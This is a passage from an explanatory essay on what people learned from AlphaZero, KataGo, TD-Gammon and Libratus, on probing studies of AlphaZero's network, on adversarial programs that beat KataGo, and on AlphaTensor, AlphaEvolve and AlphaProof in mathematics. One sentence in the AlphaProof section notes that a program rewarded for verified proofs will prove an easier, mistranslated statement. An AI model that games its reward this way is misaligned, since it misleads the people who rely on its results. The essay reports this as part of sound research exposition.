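Another game from Stavanger ties Carlsen to AlphaZero more directly. Playing Black against Wesley So, he reached a position where players usually moved a knight on move 10. In a training game, AlphaZero had instead sacrificed a pawn there by pushing it to f4, and Sadler and Regan had analysed the idea in their book. Carlsen played the same move. The game ended in a draw, which counted as a win for Black under the tie-break rules.

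Nielsen's remaining examples resemble AlphaZero's play but may not derive from it. Against Levon Aronian, Carlsen castled queenside in a position where White had always castled kingside. His king looked exposed but had four squares available, compared with two for Black's. Sadler and Regan had found that AlphaZero valued such mobility more than older engines did, but Carlsen might have found the move on his own. Nielsen called it interesting and more complex than the traditional plan, but did not claim it was better.

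### How much chess players gained

The economist Tyler Cowen, who writes Marginal Revolution, accepts that AlphaZero contributed some ideas. He lists the advance of the h-pawn, the value of that pawn on h6, an occasional queen move into the corner, and a higher opinion of early twentieth-century openings such as the Queen's Gambit. But he thinks these ideas explain very little of the recent improvement in play, and that players have gained much more from the internet, which helps find talent and gives people more practice, and even from studying endgames with ordinary engines. He also doubts that AlphaZero explains much of Carlsen's unbeaten 2019.

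Cowen's figures are estimates, but data on elite play support him. Bilalić and colleagues studied over 11.6 million moves from games by the world's top 20 players, the top 20 juniors and the top 20 seniors between 1985 and 2021. They compared each move with Stockfish 16's choice. The best players improved gradually over the decades, and their progress did not visibly speed up when engines based on neural networks arrived. Their decisions got worse in 2020 and 2021, perhaps because of faster time controls and play from home during the pandemic.

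Carlsen's figures show no jump either. He went 125 games without a loss between July 2018 and October 2020, winning 42 and drawing 83. Bilalić and colleagues measured his play in 2018 and 2019 as among his best, but below his peak of 2012 and 2013.

These averages could miss some of AlphaZero's influence. The researchers left out the first ten moves of every game because top players know them by heart, but this also excluded ideas such as Carlsen's seventh move against Mamedyarov. A player may also prefer a new plan because opponents have not prepared for it, and if Stockfish rates it equal to the alternative, the average does not change.

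The same learning method thus had a large effect on opening play in Go and hardly any measurable effect on elite chess. Bilalić and colleagues suggest that Go players had more to learn. They put the best human Go player at almost 4,000 rating points, the best program before DeepMind's at about 2,000, and AlphaZero at over 5,000. Go players therefore suddenly gained a superhuman program to learn from. In chess, the top engines were already at around 3,050 when the best people were at 2,850, and players had been learning from stronger engines for a decade.

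### Backgammon and poker

Backgammon players had also learned from a machine, a generation earlier. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro of IBM built TD-Gammon, whose neural network learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself. With some opening rolls, experts used to place a single piece on a valuable point, where the opponent could hit it, and hope to cover it on the next turn. TD-Gammon rated it better to separate the two pieces furthest from home. Experts compared the two plays by having computers play out the resulting positions many times, and leading players changed their openings accordingly.

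In January 2017, Libratus, a poker program built by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, beat four professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold 'em. It often made overbets, which are bets larger than the pot, in situations where professionals would have bet less. An overbet can put pressure on an opponent with a middling hand if the player makes such bets with both very strong hands and bluffs. Professionals began to use overbets more, but it is hard to establish how much of that came from Libratus, because some players had made such bets before and commercial programs that calculate poker strategies were spreading at the same time.

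The programs found their new strategies in different ways. TD-Gammon relied mainly on its evaluation of positions and looked only a turn or two ahead. Libratus calculated an approximate equilibrium, a strategy that limits how much any opponent can exploit it, and refined that strategy during play. AlphaGo combined neural networks with a deep tree search. An expert who adopts an opening play or a bet size can't tell from its success which method produced it.

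### What adoption can establish

Widespread use by experts is good evidence that people could learn an idea, which is one of the two things Hughes and colleagues require of an open-ended system. It is weaker evidence that the idea is valuable, since players also copy whatever the latest winner does. The evidence of value is stronger for the Go opening sequences and the backgammon plays, because players or researchers compared them with the alternatives. Carlsen's pawn advances suit his style and trouble strong opponents, but nobody has shown that they improved his results.

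The number of ideas that professionals adopt from a program would be a poor measure of its inventiveness. The difference in adoption between Go and chess depends heavily on how much players already knew and whether they could consult the program. Players also adopt only what they can use. A sacrifice that works only if followed by 30 exact moves may be AlphaZero's most original idea in a game and still be useless to a grandmaster.

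Adoption by professionals cannot show that a program could find good ideas without a list of options, exact consequences and an automatic score. Players who learn from an engine benefit from the same conditions. A professional can try a surprising joseki on KataGo and see the best reply to every alternative within seconds. A scientist or a general who receives a surprising suggestion usually has no such check, so even a good suggestion might spread slowly or not at all.

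Players also contributed ideas of their own. The long joseki in Shin Jin-seo's second game came from engines, but it was his idea to use it to leave less of the board open and protect a handicap. Some of the new moves in the records after 2016 may also be human ideas that players found while exploring positions with an engine, and a database of moves isn't enough to distinguish them from the engine's own.

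## Experiments on the trained networks

AlphaZero may have chosen the plans that players later copied because its network had learned something about chess that people had missed, or because its search calculated further than a person can. A database of moves isn't enough to determine the reason. Researchers with access to the program can investigate by examining the numbers its network computes before choosing a move, trying to teach its choices to people, and testing it on positions and rules that its usual training never covered.

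### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, Thomas McGrath and colleagues at DeepMind and Google worked with the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik to search the network for human chess concepts. AlphaZero never trained on a human game, so any concept they found must have come from self-play. They defined a concept as a function that assigns a number to each position. One function returns 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise, while others measure the mobility of the pieces or the safety of the king. Many came from the handwritten evaluation in Stockfish 8, and the researchers wrote 116 more.

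AlphaZero's network processes a position in 20 successive blocks, each of which outputs 16,384 numbers, its activations. For each concept, block and stage of training, the researchers trained a separate probe, which is a weighted sum of the activations $\mathbf{z}$:

$$\hat{c} = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{z} + b$$

Training chooses the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$ so that $\hat{c}$ comes close to the true value $c$ of the concept. It also penalises the use of many activations, so that the probe has to find the concept in the network and can't work it out for itself. The researchers then measured accuracy on 30,000 new positions:

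$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (c - \hat{c})^2}{\sum (c - \bar{c})^2}$$

Here $\bar{c}$ is the average value of the concept. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. Suppose four positions have mobility scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8, and a probe predicts 3, 4, 6 and 7. The squared errors add up to 2, and the squared distances from the average add up to 20, so $r^2$ is $1 - 2/20 = 0.9$.

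A sum over thousands of numbers might fit almost anything, so the researchers also trained probes to predict random numbers. They trained others on the raw board instead of the activations. If a probe predicts a concept much better from the activations than from the raw board, the network has done some of the computation for that concept.

The probes found many human concepts. Early in training they predicted Stockfish's total score badly, but after 64,000 of the million training steps they could predict it from the later blocks with an $r^2$ above 0.75. Accuracy for many concepts began to rise at around 32,000 steps. A second training run gave similar results. The probes never found some concepts, particularly ones about pawns. This may be a limitation of the probes, since a board usually has many pawns and each probe could use only a few activations.

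The probes could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, and they became more accurate from block to block. A network can't compute this without considering the opponent's possible moves, so McGrath and colleagues infer that it looks at least one move ahead before the tree search begins. Training had apparently moved some of the calculation into the network, so judging a position without search may still involve calculation as well as knowledge.

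A mismatch between the network and a human concept also doesn't necessarily mean that the network has learned something new. In 12 test positions, a probe predicted a far better score for White than Stockfish gave, and in all of them White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore such a capture because its search plays out exchanges before evaluating the position. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the capture.

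The researchers also tried to predict the network's value estimates from six of Stockfish's broad concepts. Material became important first, at about 16,000 steps, followed by king safety, threats and mobility from about 32,000. Kramnik, who had not yet seen these figures, compared games between successive versions and described a similar order. He thought the version at 32,000 steps beat the one at 16,000 because it could evaluate material. He found the version at 64,000 steps somewhat better at everything, but mainly at evaluating attacks on the king.

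AlphaZero's choice of first moves developed differently from that of human players, however. Nearly all recorded games before 1800 began by advancing the king's pawn two squares, and players gradually took up other first moves. AlphaZero started with all 20 first moves about equally likely and then came to favor fewer of them. On a standard measure of spread, human players went from the equivalent of 1.3 equally likely first moves to 3.7 by the end of the twentieth century, while AlphaZero went from 20 to seven or eight. Random noise in its training games probably accounts for part of the remaining variety.

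Chance also affected which moves AlphaZero preferred. In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black can reply with a knight move, the Berlin Defence, or by moving the a-pawn one square. Chess theorists consider the two replies about equal. In two of four training runs, the network gave the Berlin a probability of around 90 per cent, and in the other two it gave the pawn move a probability nearly as high. A preference that commentators attribute to AlphaZero may therefore be specific to the training run they saw.

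A probe shows that activations vary with a concept, but not that the network uses the concept to choose moves. Probing can find only concepts that somebody has already defined, so it could establish how much AlphaZero shared with human players but not what it had learned beyond them.

### Concepts missing from human games

In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for that additional knowledge. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, so that the further a position's activations lie in that direction, the more of the concept it contains. To find these directions without naming the concepts first, they compared the line of play AlphaZero's search chose with lines it examined and rejected.

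Suppose AlphaZero prefers one line because it keeps the bishops active. Some direction $\mathbf{v}$ should then give higher scores to positions along that line than to those along a rejected one:

$$\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}^{+}_t \;\geq\; \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}^{-}_t \quad \text{for every step } t$$

Here $\mathbf{z}^{+}_t$ are the activations after $t$ moves of the chosen line and $\mathbf{z}^{-}_t$ those after $t$ moves of the rejected one. The method searches for a direction that meets all these conditions and involves as few activations as possible. The researchers focused on ideas AlphaZero learned late by using positions where two strong versions, 75 rating points apart, chose different moves.

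This produced many directions, some representing familiar ideas and others useful in only one position, so the researchers filtered them in two ways. They first tested whether another network could learn the concept each direction represented. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions typical of the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on the rest. This test eliminated 97.6 per cent of the directions. For the concepts shown in the study, a network trained on examples of the concept improved much more than one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

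They then tested novelty by trying to reconstruct each direction from the activations in AlphaZero's games and from those in strong human games, using 17,184 positions from each. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction, which removed another 27.1 per cent. In one late block, the activations from AlphaZero's games also varied in about 5 per cent more independent directions than those from human games (8,269 against 7,857). The board positions were no more varied, so the difference arose in how the network processed them.

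Both sets of activations came from AlphaZero's own network, and the human set covered only a sample of positions. A concept could therefore count as novel even if a master had used it in a game outside the sample, or had known it but never had the chance to play it. The test is better evidence that an idea is uncommon in human chess than that nobody ever had it.

Schut and colleagues partly showed that such directions affect AlphaZero's choices. They took human concepts for which they had labelled puzzles and shifted the network's activations in the matching direction. When the direction fitted the concept well, the network solved more of the puzzles about it. Ordinary probes cannot give this kind of causal evidence, but it concerns the human concepts and not the new ones.

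### Four grandmasters and a dozen puzzles

The researchers then tried to teach the new concepts to four of the world's strongest players: Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player first worked through four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, choosing a move in each puzzle. They then saw the same puzzles with the lines AlphaZero had calculated. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

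The study gives the results as percentages and doesn't identify which player got which result. The puzzle counts in brackets come from multiplying each percentage by the number of puzzles that player saw.

| Player | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

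All four improved, but the fourth by only one puzzle. Their combined score rose from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. If all the puzzles were equally hard, luck alone would produce such a large gain only a few per cent of the time. But Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty and quality.

The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero positions between the two tests, although the researchers had included a similar control for the networks. The players may therefore have learned something more general, such as to expect a quiet or unnatural move whenever AlphaZero supplies the answer. Kramnik had also worked with DeepMind on AlphaZero's chess before, so he already knew something about how it plays.

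One puzzle shows how hard it is to say what the players lacked. White wanted to put a bishop on e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoking Black to push a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The grandmaster moved the bishop to e3 at once. In one possible continuation, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. This sacrifice leaves White better off if Black's pawn is on h6, because the pawn's advance has weakened Black's king, but it loses if the pawn is still on h7.

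*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* acknowledges that players often use a bishop to provoke a weakness, but suggests that the queen sacrifice may be novel. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, doubts that the example shows a missing concept. Its author thinks that people often know an idea and see it on the board but reject it because they miss a critical move several turns later, and that weighing ideas against each other is often harder than finding them. On this view, AlphaZero found the bishop move because it calculated both versions of the sacrifice, and the grandmaster missed it because they didn't calculate enough.

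The players' comments support the objection. In the final test they often mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose another. Schut and colleagues suggest that the players had learned the concept but trusted more familiar strategies. Alternatively, they may have already known the idea but couldn't calculate well enough to be sure of it.

The improvement is harder to explain by this objection, since looking at 12 solutions doesn't make a grandmaster much better at calculating. The experiment with networks also counts against the objection. Researchers tested the earlier version of AlphaZero without any search, taking the move its network rated most probable. After training on examples, it chose the final version's move more often in positions it had not seen. Something in those positions therefore indicates the right move before a player has fully calculated the lines.

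Concepts may also guide calculation, since a player who hasn't learned that such a bishop move can matter may never calculate it. The grandmasters could have improved because they knew better which moves to consider, even if the lines were as hard to calculate as before. That knowledge would still be valuable, but it resembles the new weighing of familiar factors in AlphaZero's matches more than a wholly new idea.

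Some of the teaching failed. One concept involved playing for space and active pieces while behind in material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one such puzzle before studying the solutions but missed it in another afterward. The grandmaster rejected the right pawn advance because one reply seemed to keep Black's extra material, but in AlphaZero's evaluation, that reply left a rook badly placed. The researchers think the concept may need more examples or may be hard for people.

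### Puzzles that defeat a single AlphaZero

People also have chess knowledge that AlphaZero lacks. In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) collected positions that chess players chose or composed to confuse engines and that people can mostly solve. One set of 53 includes fortresses, in which a player with far less material can draw because the opponent cannot break through. It also includes positions named after the physicist Roger Penrose. In the original Penrose position, White draws by keeping the king on white squares, and any other move loses.

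A version of AlphaZero that had trained for less than a day solved about 4 per cent of this set and 12 per cent of another set of long puzzles, even with a million simulations per position. In the original Penrose position, which is a draw, its network gave every legal move the same probability and predicted a win for White. After the search, the program predicted a loss.

More search may do little to correct such a mistake. Averaging over many positions helps when the network overrates some and underrates others, as Silver and colleagues argued for AlphaZero. But in a fortress, nearly every position the search can reach is a version of the same fortress, so the network may repeat the same error thousands of times. The draw by repetition or the fifty-move rule can also be too many moves away for the search to find.

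The researchers then let AlphaZero start some of its training games from the puzzle positions. They did not give it the solutions, so it had to find them by playing both sides. After this training, it solved 96 per cent of the set with the fortresses and 76 per cent of the long puzzles. With further changes, such as also starting games from the middle of a solution and choosing moves more randomly, it solved all of the fortress set and 94 per cent of the long puzzles. AlphaZero's method could therefore learn these positions, but its ordinary self-play had rarely reached similar ones.

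How well AlphaZero's training carried over to new positions depended on how similar they were to the ones it had trained on. When the researchers trained it on part of the set that includes the fortresses and tested it on the rest, it solved 88 per cent. When they trained it on one Penrose position and tested it on another, it solved only 12 per cent. A person who understands why one fortress holds can often recognise another, but AlphaZero seems to have needed many related examples.

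Zahavy and colleagues also asked whether a team of different players could find what a single player misses. They trained ten players in one network, with an extra input that told the network which player's turn it was. One player, which they numbered 0, received a reward only for results. The other nine received a mixed reward:

$$r = \lambda\, r_{\text{game}} + (1-\lambda)\, r_{\text{diversity}}$$

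The second part encouraged a player to place its pieces differently from the most similar player in the team. It shrank to zero once the two differed by a set amount, so training then focused on winning. Together, the ten players played as many training games as a single AlphaZero would have.

The players came to choose different openings, castle at different times and build different pawn structures. None had trained on the puzzles. For each puzzle, all ten searched for a move, and a simple rule then picked one player's answer, based mostly on how highly each player rated its own position.

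On 200 hard puzzles collected by computer chess enthusiasts, the rule's choices solved about 9 per cent more than player 0 alone, even with 100 million simulations per position. The team also solved two notoriously hard Penrose positions. The gains were much smaller on most of the other sets, and the rule did no better than player 0 on the fortress set.

Counting every puzzle that at least one of the ten players solved, the team solved about 16 per cent more of the enthusiasts' puzzles than player 0 did alone. But the rule for choosing among the players often picked one that had not found the solution. Getting the full gain would have required a verifier, an automatic check of whether a proposed solution is correct. The result of a chess game is such a check, but it comes too late to help a player choose the next move.

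Ten players also get more attempts than one player, so the researchers compared the team with a single player that searched repeatedly with different random choices. The varied team solved more puzzles across team sizes. Combining separate training runs of ordinary AlphaZero also helped, which fits the differences McGrath's group found between runs in the Ruy Lopez.

In fast games, player 0 was about 30 rating points stronger than AlphaZero, and the team as a whole was about 50 points stronger. The team's figure comes from choosing, for each opening, the player with the best results in other games from that opening. It would be harder to achieve in an opening the team had not tried before.

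A plan that a single AlphaZero misses may still be within reach of AlphaZero's method. In Wiggins's terms, all ten players had the same rules $R$ but somewhat different techniques $T$, so together they could reach more of the space than any one of them. A superhuman player also hasn't necessarily found most of what there is to find. AlphaZero plays far better than any person, but it missed draws that people can find.

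### Nine changes to the rules

*Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero*, by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at DeepMind, examines nine variants of chess, each of which alters one rule. According to McGrath and colleagues, Kramnik proposed the changes. Two variants remove or restrict castling, and five change how pawns move, for example by letting them step sideways or back. In another, players can capture their own pieces. In the last, leaving the opponent without a legal move (stalemate) wins the game instead of drawing it.

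The researchers only had to change the list of legal moves and the simulator that applied it. They then trained a new network for each variant, from random weights, for a million steps. Each resulting program played 10,000 fast games and 1,000 slower ones against itself.

AlphaZero heavily used the moves that the new rules allowed. When pawns could move sideways, 12 per cent of all moves were sideways pawn moves. When players could capture their own pieces, they did so in 42 per cent of the slower games, nearly always taking a pawn. In one of these games, White's rook captured a white pawn to create threats against Black's king.

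The programs also valued the pieces differently. Pawns that can move sideways are worth more, so AlphaZero often gave up a knight or bishop for two of them, which is usually a bad trade in ordinary chess. Without castling, the Berlin Defence was much less appealing. Both players in that variant also had, on average, at least one more reasonable move on each of the first 20 turns. No database of human games contained these conclusions, although people could probably have guessed some of them.

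The variants therefore show that the method can work out good play under unfamiliar rules without human examples, but people must first supply the rules. AlphaZero found good uses for sideways pawn moves only after people had added them to the game.

This work also does not refute Marcus's complaint that AlphaZero can't cope with a changed game without further training, though the researchers did not test it directly. They did not report how the network for ordinary chess would play with sideways pawns. Its search would receive the new legal moves, and the exact simulator might let it play sensibly, but its probabilities and values would still come from a game without those moves.

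People also had to decide which of the games were worth playing. Self-play could estimate how many reasonable moves a player had and measure how often a variant ended in a draw. For example, counting stalemate as a win reduced draws by only 0.8 per cent in the slower games. Kramnik and others judged whether the games were attractive. Organisers in Chennai held the first tournament without castling in January 2020, and several variants are now available on Chess.com.

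### Weak play that beats KataGo

A superhuman program can meet unfamiliar situations even when the rules of its game stay the same. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. Like any player, it could only place stones or pass, but its developers could see how KataGo's network responded to any position. The program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo running at settings well above human strength. Training it took less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

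Amateurs easily beat the attacking program, but it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Ratings are based on the assumption that a player who beats a strong opponent will usually beat a weaker one too, but amateurs, the attacker and KataGo form a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors. The attacker wins by steering the game into positions where KataGo makes a blunder that a person would not make.

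KataGo treats a large group of stones that forms a closed ring as safe even when the opponent is about to capture it. More search helps, but the attacker still won 72 per cent of the games when KataGo ran 10 million simulations for each move. The same attack also works against other superhuman Go programs, and human experts who studied it can use it to beat several of them consistently without help from a computer.

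A network trained against itself can still be open to such surprises, even though a player that exploits a weakness wins games and so teaches its opponent to defend. Mathematicians can prove that the players in an idealised version of self-play eventually reach a strategy nobody can exploit. In practice, both sides share the same network. If it misjudges rings, neither side has a reason to create one or to attack it, and the error can survive millions of games.

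In December 2022, KataGo's developer began to repair the weakness by starting some of its training games from positions with such rings, at first 0.08 per cent of games and later a few tenths of a per cent. The new versions defended well against the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new attackers against these versions. They also built a stronger defence by training an attacker and a defended version of KataGo in turn over nine rounds.

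| Defended program | Simulations per move | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

The repairs made attacks harder, especially when KataGo had plenty of time to search. But most of the new attackers won with a version of the ring that differed only in its size, its shape or the stones inside it. One attacker exploited a separate weakness, where KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit and then can't recapture because a rule forbids repeating an earlier position. KataGo had trained under that rule, and its network received a list of the moves the rule prohibits.

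Tseng and colleagues also tested whether the network's design caused the weakness. KataGo's network combines information from small neighbouring areas, which might make it bad at recognising a ring that stretches across the board. They trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached professional strength but still lost to rings. The researchers now suspect that self-play is the cause, because playing against an identical opponent does little to push a program to explore unusual positions.

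By mid-2024, none of the three repairs had withstood a newly trained attacker. Shin Jin-seo's two wins against KataGo in July 2026 came with a two-stone handicap and do not show whether the weakness remains.

The attacks show that KataGo's strength against professionals is a poor guide to how it will do against an opponent that plays strangely on purpose. This weakness should have been easy to avoid in Go, since an attacker has only a few hundred legal moves each turn and the defending program is far stronger than any human. The attacks do not undermine KataGo's judgement of ordinary positions, such as its approval of move 37, because the rings it misjudges hardly ever arise in normal games.

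The attacker also discovered a strategy that people had not found. It started from random settings and used only legal moves, and strong players later learned the strategy from it. The strategy works only against programs with this weakness, whereas AlphaZero's plans work against a wide range of opponents. Still, both came from the same kind of training, with the exact rules of the game and an automatic score at the end.

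AlphaZero and KataGo therefore contain structure that goes beyond human practice, and people can learn some of it. But that structure is reliable only under the rules and in the kinds of positions used in training. People play Go far worse on average, but they can sometimes correct a mistake with much less experience. A novice who has heard about the ring can watch for it in any size or shape, whereas KataGo trained on many thousands of games with rings and still lost to a slightly different one.

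## The same methods applied to mathematics and algorithms

Mathematics is an obvious place to try AlphaZero's method outside board games, because a verifier can reject a faulty proof before anyone relies on it. A program's mistake in a proof may therefore do no harm, whereas a Go program that misjudges a ring of stones can lose the game. To apply the method, someone first has to recast the problem as a game, with moves, consequences that the program can compute, and a score.

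### Matrix multiplication as a game

A matrix is a table of numbers, and the product of two 2×2 matrices is another 2×2 matrix. If $a_1$ to $a_4$ are the entries of the first matrix, read row by row, and $b_1$ to $b_4$ those of the second, the top left entry of the product is $a_1b_1 + a_2b_3$. Each of the four entries takes two multiplications, so the whole product takes eight. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that uses only seven. It multiplies sums of entries and then adds and subtracts the results.

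The saving grows with the size of the matrices because the entries can themselves be matrices. A 4×4 matrix can be treated as a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks. The school method takes 64 multiplications for two 4×4 matrices. Strassen's method takes seven multiplications of blocks, each of which takes seven multiplications of numbers, so 49 in all.

DeepMind adapted AlphaZero to look for better methods and called the result AlphaTensor. Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, describe it as the player of a one-person game. The position is a three-dimensional table, or tensor, that records which products each entry of the result still needs. For 2×2 matrices it starts with eight 1s, one for each product in the school method. On each turn the player chooses three lists of coefficients. The list $u$ gives a weighted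 sum of the first matrix's entries and $v$ a weighted sum of the second's. The program multiplies the two sums, and $w$ determines which entries of the result receive the product. The game then subtracts this contribution from the table:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} - u \otimes v \otimes w$$

The game ends when every entry in the table is zero. The player loses one point per move, so the best possible game gives the method with the fewest multiplications. A player who runs out of moves loses more points, based on an estimate of how many multiplications are still missing.

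Strassen's method shows why good play is hard to find. One of its steps multiplies $a_1+a_4$ by $b_1+b_4$ and adds the product to the top left and bottom right entries of the result. A move from the school method clears one of the eight 1s in the table. Strassen's step, if played first, clears two but creates six new non-zero entries, so the total rises from eight to 12. The remaining six moves clear all 12. A player that judged positions by counting non-zero entries would reject the step, much as a chess engine that puts too much weight on material rejects a sound sacrifice.

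| Part of the game | In AlphaTensor's game | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The products still missing | Researchers, using decades of earlier theory |
| Moves | Three lists of coefficients from a fixed set | Researchers |
| Consequence of a move | Exact subtraction | Arithmetic |
| Score | One point lost per multiplication | Researchers |
| Choice of moves | A sequence that clears the table | AlphaTensor |

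The set of possible moves is fixed, as in Go, but enormous. In arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1 and $1+1=0$, a move for 4×4 matrices consists of 48 coefficients, which gives about 280 trillion combinations. The network can't rate them all, so it samples candidates and the search compares only those. Fawzi and colleagues also trained it on five million artificial puzzles, which they made by choosing the moves first and calculating the starting table from them.

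AlphaTensor found a method with 47 multiplications for 4×4 matrices modulo 2, the first improvement on Strassen's 49 in that arithmetic. In ordinary arithmetic it only matched 49, though it found more than 14,000 essentially different ways of doing so. It beat the record for some other sizes, such as a 4×5 matrix times a 5×5 matrix, where it reduced the number of multiplications from 80 to 76.

AlphaTensor also solved small cases of multiplying a vector by a skew-symmetric matrix, in which entries mirrored across the diagonal are negatives of each other. The researchers noticed a pattern in its solutions, extended it to every size and proved that the resulting method works. The method needs about half as many multiplications as the best one known before. AlphaTensor could not have produced the general rule itself, because each of its games concerned matrices of one size.

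AlphaTensor cut the lowest known number of multiplications for 5×5 matrices modulo 2 from 98 to 96. Within days, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer reduced it to 95 in *The FBHHRBNRSSSHK-Algorithm for Multiplication* (2022), using a search with no neural network. People had apparently explored the space of such algorithms much less thoroughly than chess openings, so a new record was weaker evidence of unusual insight than it seemed.

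### AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications

DeepMind's next record came from a different kind of system, described in *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025). A language model, a network trained to predict text, proposes changes to a computer program. An automatic evaluator runs and scores each new version. The best versions go into a database, and the language model sees some of them as examples when it proposes further changes.

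For matrix multiplication, AlphaEvolve began with an ordinary program that adjusts coefficients little by little until the errors vanish. It rewrote parts of that program, and one version found a method with 48 multiplications for 4×4 matrices of complex numbers. The method uses fractions and imaginary numbers as coefficients, so AlphaTensor could not have found it while choosing only from the whole numbers from −2 to 2. Fawzi and colleagues had warned that fixing the set of possible coefficients in advance might rule out good methods, and suggested that a future program search for the set as well.

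In Wiggins's terms, AlphaEvolve changed the technique $T$ directly because it rewrote the search program, but people still supplied the test of success. Hassabis calls the new multiplication method AlphaEvolve's "own Move 37 moment" and compares its search through computer code with AlphaGo's search for moves. Dean, by contrast, counts AlphaTensor and AlphaProof as specialised versions of the AlphaGo recipe but doubts that AlphaEvolve took its main ideas from that recipe. AlphaEvolve has no value network and no self-play, so its success is evidence about language models combined with an evaluator more than about AlphaZero's method.

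Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic soon improved on AlphaEvolve's method in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025), transforming it into one that needs only rational numbers. An older method, from Abraham Waksman's *On Winograd's Algorithm for Inner Products* (1970), takes only 46 multiplications, but it relies on $xy$ being equal to $yx$. That fails when $x$ and $y are blocks of a larger matrix, so Waksman's method can't be extended to larger and larger matrices as Strassen's can.

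For a method that does work on blocks, $R$ multiplications for the 4×4 case mean that the work for large $N \times N$ matrices grows roughly as $N$ to the power $\log_4 R$:

| Method | Arithmetic | Multiplications | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| School method | Any | 64 | 3 |
| Strassen, applied twice | Any | 49 | 2.807 |
| AlphaEvolve | Complex numbers | 48 | 2.792 |
| AlphaTensor | Modulo 2 | 47 | 2.777 |

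Theorists proved long ago that the exponent can be as low as about 2.37, but their arguments concern enormous matrices and give no practical program. In October 2026 OpenAI published a claim of 2.25. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) quotes the mathematician Steven Strogatz, who compared the improvement to Bob Beamon's long jump, which broke the world record by an extraordinary margin. A program has to write proofs to produce a theorem about matrices of all sizes, and AlphaTensor's game has no move for that.

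### AlphaProof and a language of moves

Hassabis calls AlphaProof the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture. AlphaProof treats proving a theorem as a game played in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes the game. The position is the list of statements still to prove, together with the available assumptions, and a move is a line of Lean code called a tactic. Lean either rejects the line or computes the new position, and the game ends when nothing remains to prove.

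Suppose the task is to prove that the sum of two even numbers, $m$ and $n$, is even. One tactic turns the assumption that $m$ is even into $m = r + r$ for some whole number $r$, and another turns the assumption that $n$ is even into $n = s + s$. The next supplies $r+s$ as half of the sum. That leaves the equation $m + n = (r+s)+(r+s)$, which a tactic for simple algebra can prove.

These moves are text, so nobody can list them all. A tactic may state an intermediate claim, which the program must then prove and can use afterwards. Choosing a helpful claim is often the creative part of a proof, and Lean's grammar allows infinitely many claims. Human mathematicians who work in Lean have the same options, so the complaint that a program only picked from the available moves would apply equally to them.

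AlphaProof learned from about 80 million problems that another model had translated into Lean from ordinary mathematical language. For the hardest problems, it also generated many variants of each one and trained on those. People translated the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved three of the six, and a companion program for geometry solved another. Together they reached the silver medal standard, although AlphaProof took up to three days on a problem.

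That translation can introduce errors that the verifier can't detect. Lean checks whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but not whether the statement matches what the mathematicians meant. A program rewarded for proofs will therefore prove an easier, mistranslated statement as readily as the intended one.

### From a literature search to open problems

Early claims about open problems showed how easily people can overrate novelty. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that the company's GPT-5 model had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found existing papers that contained the solutions. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website listing the problems, had marked them as open only because he didn't know of a solution.

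Two months later Google DeepMind ran its research system Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't* reports that evaluators could clearly judge 200 of its answers. They found 137 wrong and counted only 13 (6.5 per cent) as useful. Many of the other 50 were correct only under a reading of the question that Erdős can't have intended.

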